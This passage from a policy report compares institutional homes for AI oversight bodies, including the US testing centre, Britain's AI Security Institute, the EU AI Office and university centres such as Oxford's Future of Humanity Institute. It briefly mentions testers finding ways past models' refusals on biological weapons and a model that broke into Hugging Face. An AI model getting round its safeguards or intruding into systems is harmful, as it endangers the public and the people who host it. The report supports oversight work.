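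Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 30 June. He praised NIST's team as a resource that leading AI companies trust, and credited the centre with showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In the five older cases, strong outside support was associated with better results. CAISI's support from both parties and a leading company did not prevent the halt, perhaps because none of these supporters could give orders to the White House.

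ABC News overstated matters in reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST released its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, five weeks after the reported halt. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model anyone can download, was probably the most capable model of its kind at its release and about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models, but it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models.

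The centre has also kept publishing guidance. NIST's recent news includes practices for handling incidents during model training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. So the loss is probably narrower than ABC News suggests and consists mainly of findings about particular American models.

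The risk of helping an attacker is a reasonable ground for withholding attack details about an unreleased American model, but it does not explain why the centre couldn't publish a short summary of the kinds of test the model had failed. A defender of the halt could argue that the public needs a warning about Chinese models because they are already on the internet. But publishing the weaknesses of foreign models alone also suits an agency with a duty to promote American ones, whatever the officials' reasons were.

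Some results about American models still reach the public through companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The best models answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

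The government chose the subject and Scale did most of the work, which was sensible for a centre with so few staff. But Scale hopes to build more such tests, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought nearly half of the company in 2025. A public body that relies on such partners to publish has to trust them to report results even when they embarrass the partners' owners.

### The unpublished framework and the Super Intelligence Force

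The voluntary testing framework is separate from the centre's own reports and was still unreleased in September 2026, according to CBS News. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit organisation, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The national cyber director's office then sent a letter declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It is hard to see why the whole framework must stay secret. Publishing the test questions could help a company prepare for them, but publishing who runs the tests, how long they take and what happens after a failure would carry little risk.

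Congress has not learned much from the Commerce Department either. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the department had not formally answered any of her requests for information in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Lofgren belongs to the opposition and her complaint covers the whole department, so it is not evidence of a special effort to hide the centre's work.

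On 29 September the president ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so CAISI became CAISSI. Days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force is to carry out a voluntary accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). Such a body could take over part of CAISSI's standards work.

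Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns arrived and left. In November, two former officials described informal reporting to the White House, which appears to be part of the same move.

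People who want the centre to matter have reason to welcome this. A small office deep inside a department can find a serious danger and be unable to make anyone act on it, while an official who works for the president's science adviser can raise the matter the same day. White House attention might also bring money, but there was no sign of any new funding by November, and Cairncross was one of the officials reported to have ordered the halt to publications. Because the arrangement is informal, if someone softens a finding before it reaches the public, neither Congress nor a court would know whose decision it was.

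### What CAISSI formally is

CAISI is formally an office inside NIST, although the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department in an article that also mentioned NIST. Lutnick said in 2025 that CAISI would "continue to operate within NIST", and NIST (2025) repeated this a week later in slides for its advisory committee. The title page of the July 2026 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* carries the names of both CAISI and NIST. CAISI's draft guidance appears in a NIST series, and NIST's director is CAISI's acting head. "Independent" may mean that CAISI is outside NIST's laboratories, but it has no legal protection from the department or the president.

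The second renaming did not change the centre's duties on paper. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the list of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The official description therefore leaves out nearly all of what happened to the centre in 2026. Between the two versions, the NSA gained the power to decide which models the testing scheme covers, the centre's reports on leading models reportedly stopped, and its leaders began answering to the White House.

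NIST seems to have helped CAISI more than it hindered it. In May 2026 a computer scientist from one of NIST's laboratories and a member of CAISI gave a joint presentation on how the government should respond to AI failures (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). CAISI's guidance on incidents followed later that year. But in July NIST opened a separate platform for grading AI models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Two groups in one laboratory now test models, which could mean useful specialisation or duplicated work.

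A House bill would put the centre into law, rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The $20 million is uncertain because authorising money only permits later spending bills to provide it.

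The bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to change the centre's tasks by press release. A president could still choose its director and read its findings first, unless Congress also wrote rules about those things. The FRONTIER Act and the other plans for a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to settle the same questions.

### How a British ministry built a research institute

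The British institute grew out of the 2023 taskforce. Its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to the technology secretary and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In the taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth wrote that the department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI when the work began. By May 2024, according to its fourth report, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it announced an office in San Francisco. By 2025 it had over 100 technical staff.

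Money was the obvious attraction. The taskforce had £100 million before it had produced any results, and the institute later had about £66 million a year. The institute could offer senior researchers up to about £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn but much less than a leading AI company would pay. It could do this because the civil service has allowances for scarce technical skills, and because its pay rules proved flexible once the prime minister wanted the institute to succeed.

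Geoffrey Irving wrote *Reflections on AISI* in May 2026, on leaving the institute to found a non-profit research organisation. Irving had joined from Google DeepMind as a research director and later became chief scientist. Irving had expected to give up most technical safety research for policy advice, but came to think that this had been a mistake. Companies have better access to models and more computing power, but Irving thinks their safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of ideas, which leaves plenty for outsiders to do.

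Irving had a useful audience in government, and within days of arriving was helping to get the technical wording right in the Seoul commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. Irving also wrote that friction with the rest of government had eased, because an office that uses its freedom to produce results tends to be given more. In the Forest Service, by contrast, older work crowded out new goals for decades. Irving was recruiting a successor in the same essay and clearly loved the job, so other employees may have found the friction worse.

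Britain gained access to AI models through political agreements rather than law. Sunak announced in June 2023 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the country early access to their models, and the Bletchley Park summit that November produced a broader promise of government testing. Companies were slow to keep these promises, and the press reported in spring 2024 that most had not yet allowed testing before release. By the end of that year, the institute had tested several unreleased models. It said from the start that it was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe.

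The institute's researchers find weaknesses that developers have missed, such as ways to get past a model's refusal to help with biological weapons, and developers can fix them before release. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, as long as they value the help more than they fear delay or publicity. Reports in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let the institute test new models suggest that companies' willingness to cooperate can change quickly.

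### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

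Kyle's two statements are hard to reconcile, but the change was smaller than the new name suggests. The institute's founding document had listed harms to society, including bias, among its subjects. The change removed bias from its scope, a decision that the Ada Lovelace Institute and others criticised. Research on loss of control continued. In July 2025 the institute announced about £15 million in grants for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Irving began spending more of his time advising teams across the institute, with alignment as his remaining specialism.

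The cut to bias testing still matters, because a tester with access to models from several companies is unusually well placed to compare their biases, and existing British regulators mostly look at one use of AI at a time. One argument for the change is that bias in lending and hiring is already unlawful, while no regulator was looking at whether a model could help to build a weapon. A specialist body with limited staff should probably do the work nobody else is doing. An elected minister redirected the work, and critics could see the change and object to it.

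The name probably also had a political purpose, because "security" was easier to defend in Washington than "safety". Three days before the renaming, at a summit in Paris, Vance had attacked excessive regulation of AI, and the British government had joined the United States in declining to sign the final declaration. On the day of the renaming, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

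That agreement points to a conflict of interest within the science and technology ministry, which wants AI companies to invest in Britain and the government to buy their products, but also employs the people who test those products. There is no public evidence that the ministry has suppressed a test result to please a company. But the institute has no basis in statute, so it could not easily stop the ministry from doing so.

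In November 2024 Kyle promised legislation to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of the department. No such law was in force when the companies reportedly withheld their models in September 2026. This was neglect by the government, since the institute could not give itself a legal right to test anything.

### The European AI Office

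The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of January 2024, and the AI Act, which took effect that August, gave the office legal responsibilities. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models and respect copyright law, and those whose models may pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Outside experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

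Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or hire experts to do so, order changes, and take a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the American nor the British body has such powers. But most of the duties begin only when a company puts a model on the European market, so the Commission may have little power over a model that a company trains in California and uses only internally, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

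Four months is too short to judge enforcement. The part of the Commission that hosts the AI Office also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its first fine under that law, against X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case. When X's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people in early 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act because its AI Act powers over models had not yet begun.

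Staffing is a more immediate concern for the EU's AI Office. It had about 125 people in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and officials who fund research, and only one of its five original units dealt with AI safety. EU staff rules make recruitment slow and generally require EU citizenship, which excludes many experienced researchers. To get some of the skills it lacked, the office offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for outside help in testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can send the office a formal warning about a model, so the office does not have to rely only on its own staff to notice dangers.

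Critics worry about who makes the final decision. The AI Act gives the power to fine companies to the Commission rather than the AI Office, and the Commission's political leaders also want a European AI industry. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. That same week the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The same conflict exists inside the AI Office, where other units promote the technology. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, which has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. CAISI's official duties include resisting such rules.

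In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It said the technical standards companies needed were late, which was true, but businesses had also campaigned for a pause. The duties for general-purpose models, which the AI Office enforces, had started on time that August, even though dozens of European company heads had asked for a two-year delay. The November proposal would also have given the office more power over AI products whose developer built the underlying model. The proposed delay suggests that the Commission gives way on some rules when industry presses hard enough, but it does not seem to be depriving the AI Office of support.

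### Twenty-seven choices of host

The AI Act leaves oversight of most uses of AI to national authorities, which each member state could choose for itself. Spain created a new agency, AESIA, in 2023, before legislators had finished the act. Germany chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, electricity and railways. Italy divided the work between its agencies for digital government and cybersecurity. Ireland named more than a dozen existing regulators and planned a new office to coordinate them.

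The national authorities that enforce the EU AI Act could provide the best evidence anywhere on how to host AI regulation, because they all apply the same law. The act requires them to work independently and without bias. Italy was criticised on this ground because it chose two agencies that answer to the government over the data protection authority, which is independent of the government and had wanted the job. Many states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and the delay to the high-risk rules would postpone much of the work that could reveal differences between them. The late appointments were the fault of national governments, since in many countries the host agencies had not yet been given the task.

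### Was it the host or the government?

| Change | Kind | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| US: no increase over $10 million, 2024–2026 | Neglect | Congress |
| US: new tasks, June 2025 | Redirection | Commerce secretary, for the president |
| US: halt to reports, June 2026 | Unannounced order | White House officials |
| US: no permanent director since July 2026 | Neglect | The administration |
| US: informal reporting to the White House | Unannounced arrangement | White House, reportedly with the commerce secretary's consent |
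| UK: bias dropped, February 2025 | Redirection | Technology secretary |
| UK: no legal right to test models | Neglect | Ministers |
| EU: proposed delay to high-risk rules | Proposed redirection | The Commission, which is also the host |
| EU: national authorities named late | Neglect | National governments |

Particular officials decided to halt the reports and change the reporting line, so these changes were not drift. They were not redirection in the full sense either, because nobody announced them and the official task list stayed the same. Critics can argue with an open change, but these two came out through leaks. At a less newsworthy office, outsiders might not have noticed the same changes.

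None of the nine is a clear case of drift. The centre's growing reliance on guidance documents, which NIST has always produced, comes closest. But guidance was also the first task on Lutnick's list, and an office that can't publish its findings on American models will naturally publish something else. Drift is also slow. The Fed's neglect of mortgage rules took fourteen years to become obvious to everyone, and these bodies are about three years old.

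The differences between these bodies reflect how much the people at the top wanted the testing done and its results known. A host's duty to promote industry is another factor that cannot explain them, because the Commerce Department, the British ministry and the Commission all want their AI companies to grow. Sunak's closeness to the British taskforce brought it money and staff. The White House is also close to CAISI, but so far this has led to an order to publish less.

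A separate American agency would have avoided some of these problems. If Congress had created it by statute with its own head, Lutnick could not have rewritten its tasks in a press release. If it had also had its own budget, $10 million would have looked very odd for a national regulator. It might still have lost its director, since the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies was at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter* and he had already dismissed a nuclear safety commissioner. A separate agency that existed only by executive order would have had no more protection than CAISI.

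In June 2026 the American centre lacked, above all, a legal duty to publish. If a statute had required a public summary of every completed test, with a classified annex for dangerous details, officials could not have withheld a summary without breaking the law or asking Congress to change it. Congress could impose that duty on an office inside NIST as easily as on a new agency. The British institute lacks a right of access, which ministers could likewise give it without moving it out of the department.

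Separating AI oversight from politics is harder in the European Union because the EU's highest court has, since a 1958 judgment, limited how much discretion the Commission may hand to an outside agency. A separate European AI agency could test models and recommend fines, but the Commission would probably still have to make the most political decisions. Publishing the agency's recommendation before the Commission acted on it would at least show when commissioners had overruled the experts.

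## AI governance research inside universities

Ministers and presidents can redirect a testing body inside their own government, as the American and British cases showed. Giving some of the work to universities can reduce that risk, because in most democracies universities do not take orders from a minister. Universities have supplied much of the research on AI governance and many of the people who do it. But Oxford has lost two of the field's best-known centres. It closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied threats to humanity's survival, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left the university.

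### What a university can supply

The main attraction of doing this research in a university is academic freedom. A professor with a permanent post can publish a finding that embarrasses a company or a minister, and the university is not supposed to punish this. The protection is weaker for people on short contracts, because the university can let their contracts expire. Sandberg (2024), one of the first researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), explains in a final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that the institute offered contracts of two or three years because dismissing anyone at Oxford was almost impossible. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of the people it hired.

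A university's name also gets policymakers to listen to its researchers. At least eight people from FHI spoke to the British Parliament, and in its last years the staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued the connection. Universities train the doctoral students governments will want to hire in five years, too. FHI's scholarships drew students from law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology, a range few government offices could match.

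Universities are also at some distance from government and industry, but their research still needs funding. Between 2005 and 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford got about 60% of its money from the Oxford Martin School, which funds research across disciplines within the university. About 20% came from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company, and FHI had to do research on insurance in return for Amlin's funding.

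### How ordinary rules cause the shortages

A university has no authority over AI companies, so it can test a model only if the developer agrees or if anyone can download it. A legislature could give a university the power to inspect companies, but inspectors have to carry out every test on time, whether or not it interests them, whereas academic freedom lets researchers choose what to study.

Universities hire slowly because they advertise posts and appoint panels to make hiring fair, and because they take care over permanent appointments, which are hard to undo. Panel members from the host department tend to prefer candidates whose work they know how to judge. Sandberg found it nearly impossible to arrange senior posts at FHI for people from disciplines other than philosophy, and hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic career.

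Universities pay staff on a scale so that people in the same grade earn similar amounts. A university that paid an AI engineer several times a historian's salary would have to justify the difference to its other staff. UK AISI used special allowances to get round a similar problem in the civil service, but FHI had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay structure even when donors had given it millions of pounds.

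Secrecy conflicts with the purpose of a university, which is to teach and publish. Students and visitors from many countries share its buildings and computers, and doctoral theses normally become public. American export rules add to the difficulty, because they exempt basic research only if the researchers are free to publish it. Universities that do secret work usually put it in a separate laboratory with its own guards and security clearances, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology does at its Lincoln Laboratory, so the work is mostly cut off from the rest of the university.

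Policy work does little for a researcher's career because promotion panels mainly count publications. A briefing that changes a bill within a week may help less than an article that appears two years later. This is the multitask problem again, since influence on a law is much harder to count than papers and citations. Governments can change the incentive. In Britain's 2021 research assessment, effects outside academia made up a quarter of each department's score. Salmon and Coe (2026), in *A suite of changes to Research England funding, unpacked*, report that Research England, which funds research at English universities, will also change its targeted support for policy engagement from 2027–28. But such money goes to the university, and promotion panels may keep counting papers.

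Each of these rules protects something, such as fair hiring or open publication. If a university waives them for one centre, others will soon ask for the same treatment.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005, with three years of funding from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. In its early years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they did some work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". They also felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. This mild form of drift came from grant-makers and hiring panels rather than from any decision about FHI's purpose.

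Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of machines far more capable than people, brought FHI attention and money, and it grew to about 40 staff. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million, and the donation behind the grant was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI never spent a large part of the grant, because the faculty had too few administrators to process so much hiring and then stopped the hiring. One FHI administrator counted 308 emails in the effort to get one small grant into a usable account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

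From 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. Researchers left as their contracts ended, and by June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its website. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Being hosted by a university led FHI to lose staff and then close, even though it still had money. Reserved funds are of little use when the host controls who can be hired with them. Funds can also be hard to accept. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article by Ough in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes a team at FHI that forecast the spread of Covid-19 in the first wave and wanted to warn the whole world about a second. A donor offered to pay for the expansion, but part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers.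 The university could not easily accept it on those terms, and the expansion never happened.

### Explanations for the closure

Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" but also admits that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship with its faculty. It made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. It also kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

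Ough found people who put this more strongly, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, who wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university rebuked staff for travelling without risk assessments, and the faculty ended up paying monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, which was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. He wrote in his letter to Bostrom that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university and that FHI had suffered for it.

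These quarrels stemmed from a disagreement about what counts as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI also grew larger than the faculty that housed it, and came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The small faculty had to answer for FHI's finances, contracts and conduct, though few faculty members valued FHI's work. Unsurprisingly, the faculty wanted fewer of these duties.

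In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended and investigated him, and concluded in August that it did not consider him a racist. Andrew Anthony's article on the closure in the *Guardian* (April 2024) gave more prominence to such controversies, including FHI's ties to effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's major donors, had turned out to be a fraudster. The controversies may have made a rescue harder, but the email can't have started the decline, because the hiring freeze began more than two years before it became public. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the closure.

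Oxford has said very little about the closure. In its statement, it recognised FHI's "important contribution" and said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute. The chair of the faculty declined to speak to Ough. Almost all the detail therefore comes from FHI's staff and friends, in an article whose publisher has taken money from FHI's largest donor. The faculty's account might be less favourable to the institute.

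The Global Priorities Institute, another young centre studying very large questions in the same faculty, was still open when FHI closed, which suggests that the rules alone did not cause FHI's closure. Ough calls the institute "less zany" and "more academically legible". A centre can apparently last longer by producing the kind of work its host university already values, but doing so can also lead it to drift from its original mission.

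### GovAI's departure from Oxford

GovAI began at Yale in 2016 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then moved to Oxford, where it became FHI's largest team. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior job. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that the university would not let him hold both posts and that the centre's status at Oxford depended on his, so it became independent. Sandberg says instead that the team left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because GovAI was already considering a nonprofit with lower overheads when the DeepMind offer forced the decision.

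In its review of 2021, GovAI reported more freedom in hiring, fundraising, operations and new programmes, and said it had raised $3.8 million. It now has offices in Washington and London, and says more than a hundred people a year take part in its full-time fellowships. Former fellows work at UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and the main AI companies. Had it stayed, GovAI would have spent those years under the same freeze as FHI. But interest in AI governance grew a lot after 2022, so some of GovAI's growth would probably have happened anyway.

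The rule against a dual appointment may have been a loss or a protection, depending partly on its purpose, which GovAI's announcement doesn't give. Universities restrict outside jobs to protect their employees' time as well as their neutrality. Oxford did let three professors take joint posts at DeepMind and the university when Google bought two AI start-ups founded by Oxford researchers in 2014. A professor of computer vision who works for Google may favour its technology, but there is a good case for being stricter with Dafoe, because the head of a governance centre advises governments on how to regulate Google.

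The rule protected Oxford's name but did not remove the conflict of interest. GovAI first planned for Dafoe to co-lead the new organisation while at DeepMind. A reader of the announcement asked how such a centre could study the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decision, and that neither industry, policy nor academia would hold a majority on its board. When GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, advising from DeepMind. GovAI published a conflict-of-interest policy and said on its website that it did not accept money from private companies.

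GovAI had to build its own version of the protection it had left behind, which its board could in principle change at any time. For people who rely on the research, the rule looks more like a protection than a burden. Oxford bore most of the burden because it lost the centre.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied abuse and false claims on social media rather than AI. People who dislike an AI centre's findings could target the centre with the same methods that were used against the Observatory.

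The observatory helped run two joint projects, one on false claims about the 2020 American election and one on claims about vaccines. A committee of the House of Representatives accused the election project of working with federal officials and social media companies to violate conservatives' free speech. In May 2023 America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, sued the observatory and others on behalf of the founder of a right-wing website and an activist from Louisiana. In *U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council, and Aspen Institute’s*, the group called the projects a "mass-surveillance and censorship program" and celebrated the failure of an early attempt to dismiss the case.

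In June 2024 the press reported that Stanford was winding down its Internet Observatory. The observatory's research manager, Renée DiResta, had left after the university did not renew her contract. An article reposted by AllSides said that another Stanford centre would absorb what remained. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and pointed to continuing work on child safety. It also expressed concern about lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry", in a statement quoted in Nightingale's *Election 'disinfo' research group Stanford Internet Observatory to shut down*.

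The researchers won in court two years later. A federal judge dismissed the case on 1 July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury for which they could sue these defendants, and so lacked standing (DiResta, *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the accusations were true. It also came too late to help, because many of the researchers had already cut back their work or changed jobs, according to Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*. A radio host dropped a similar suit in January 2026 but kept the right to refile it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conservative Radio Host Ends Suit Against Stanford, Meta, TikTok* (2026).

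Leaving the university would not have kept the observatory out of court, because the plaintiffs also sued the Atlantic Council and the Aspen Institute, which are independent non-profits. Stanford could afford better lawyers than most small organisations, but a large university also has hospitals, federal research grants and thousands of students to think about, and it can let one troublesome centre shrink without much harm to itself. No public evidence proves that Stanford reasoned this way, but a centre under attack can shrink without any such reasoning if its host simply lets contracts expire.

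### The Alan Turing Institute

Five universities and a public research council created the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, according to the Bayes Centre in Edinburgh. It opened in 2015 to work on data science and added AI two years later. It is legally an independent charity, not part of any one university, but relies heavily on public money, including a £100 million grant in 2024.

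Complaints about the Alan Turing Institute's performance began well before ministers intervened. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) criticises an arrangement in which fellows kept their university posts and often gave the institute only a couple of days a week. Alex Chalmers, writing in UnHerd (2025), blames the decision to hand the institute to universities at all. The official five-year review, *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024) from UKRI, the country's main research funder, found strong evidence of good research but attached conditions to the funding, above all on governance. At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in their leaders.

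In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chairman. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle wanted defence and security at the core of the institute's work, suggested changing its leaders, and made further investment depend on delivering this vision. The next month the institute agreed to "step up" its defence work. Its chief executive resigned in September, and by the autumn it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*.

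Research on AI governance seems to have been among the losses. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reports a claim that the Alan Turing Institute's leaders told staff that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy. Both directors of the institute's public policy programme left. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the programme would close, the minister answered that the institute was independent and was handling the matter internally (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The government's spokesman, however, told Times Higher Education that an institute so reliant on public funding should expect ministers to have a say.

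This was redirection, since Kyle made his demand openly and the trustees, who had the authority to change the institute's work, accepted it, though under a threat to their funding. A charity's legal independence evidently protects it only to the extent that it has other sources of income. *Ten years of Turing (2025)*, a set of slides by a Cambridge computer scientist who had worked at the institute, complains of earlier and less public pressure, "noisy side channels from government undermining research independence".

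A minister is entitled to want defence research, and a national institute with more than a hundred projects may well have needed fewer. Lord Clement-Jones, who had criticised the 2023 white paper, complained that the country needed "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI and was losing a body that could give it, though he did not object to defence work as such. The loss mattered more because Kyle had already dropped bias from UK AISI's work in February 2025. Within six months, he had narrowed two of the public bodies best placed to study AI's effects on society.

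The new direction has continued since Kyle's departure. In April 2026 UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* judged the institute's value for money "not yet satisfactory" and recommended a single mission centred on resilience, security and defence. George Williamson took over as chief executive in May. On 30 November Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a follow-up review had found "positive progress".

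### Singapore's institute at Nanyang Technological University

In May 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money to study technologies such as those that protect private data, so it already had a budget, premises and researchers. It develops ways to test models and make them safer, and it represents Singapore in the international network of AI safety institutes. In 2025 it took part in joint tests of how AI agents behave in different languages.

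Singapore's government kept the job of writing rules. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the state agency for technology and media, published the country's framework for governing AI agents in January 2026, not the university. Academics therefore don't have to act as regulators, and the institute cannot make a company hand over a model. The arrangement gives Singapore technical skill more than independence. The centre is less distant from ministers than Oxford or Stanford would be, since the government chose it, pays for much of its work and can presumably designate another.

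### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

AI governance research continues at Oxford after FHI's closure. The university's AI Governance Initiative, housed in the Oxford Martin School, works on technical and policy questions. Its leaders are Robert Trager, an international relations specialist who had led a research team at GovAI, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher. Toby Ord, who was at FHI for most of the institute's existence, also works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School.

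The clearest difference is the host institution. The school was founded with James Martin's money to work across Oxford's faculties, and Sandberg recalls that its director expected researchers to answer the question "so what?" as well as to publish. The school offered help with policy work around the world, which a philosophy faculty has no reason to do. FHI also received money from the school for its first decade, but the philosophy faculty employed its staff, and that turned out to matter more than where the money came from.

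The initiative also works under easier conditions. It started when governments already wanted advice on AI, whereas FHI had to persuade people that the subject existed. The initiative is still too young to show that the arrangement is stable. FHI was thriving at the same age, and its troubles came after it grew larger than its host and attracted more money than the host could administer.

### Which governance jobs fit a university

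Research suits a university best of the six governance jobs. FHI and GovAI worked on the dangers of advanced AI years before any government had an office for it, and a ministry would have had trouble justifying the expense in 2005. Training fits almost as well, though GovAI shows that an organisation outside a university can also do it on a large scale.

Open methods are a third strong candidate. A university can design a test, publish it, and try it on models that anyone can download, without a company's permission. Other researchers can then find mistakes in it. Academics can contribute to standards in the same way, but a government or standards body has to adopt them. Open publication doesn't work for tests that would teach someone to build a weapon, which need a laboratory that can keep them secret.

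Universities are unsuited to compulsory testing, enforcement and licensing. Whoever does this work has to demand the model, meet a deadline, defend the result in court and stop a release if necessary, and a university's charter does not give it the powers to do this. Granting those powers would also damage what makes a university useful, because companies would sue it over its decisions and ministers would take a much closer interest in who ran it. A government can instead pay academics to design and criticise the tests while a public body runs them. To give the academics any independence, the contract should let them publish their criticism without the government's approval and should last longer than a minister is likely to stay in office.

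## Separate agencies, industry-funded bodies and protected offices: what each secures

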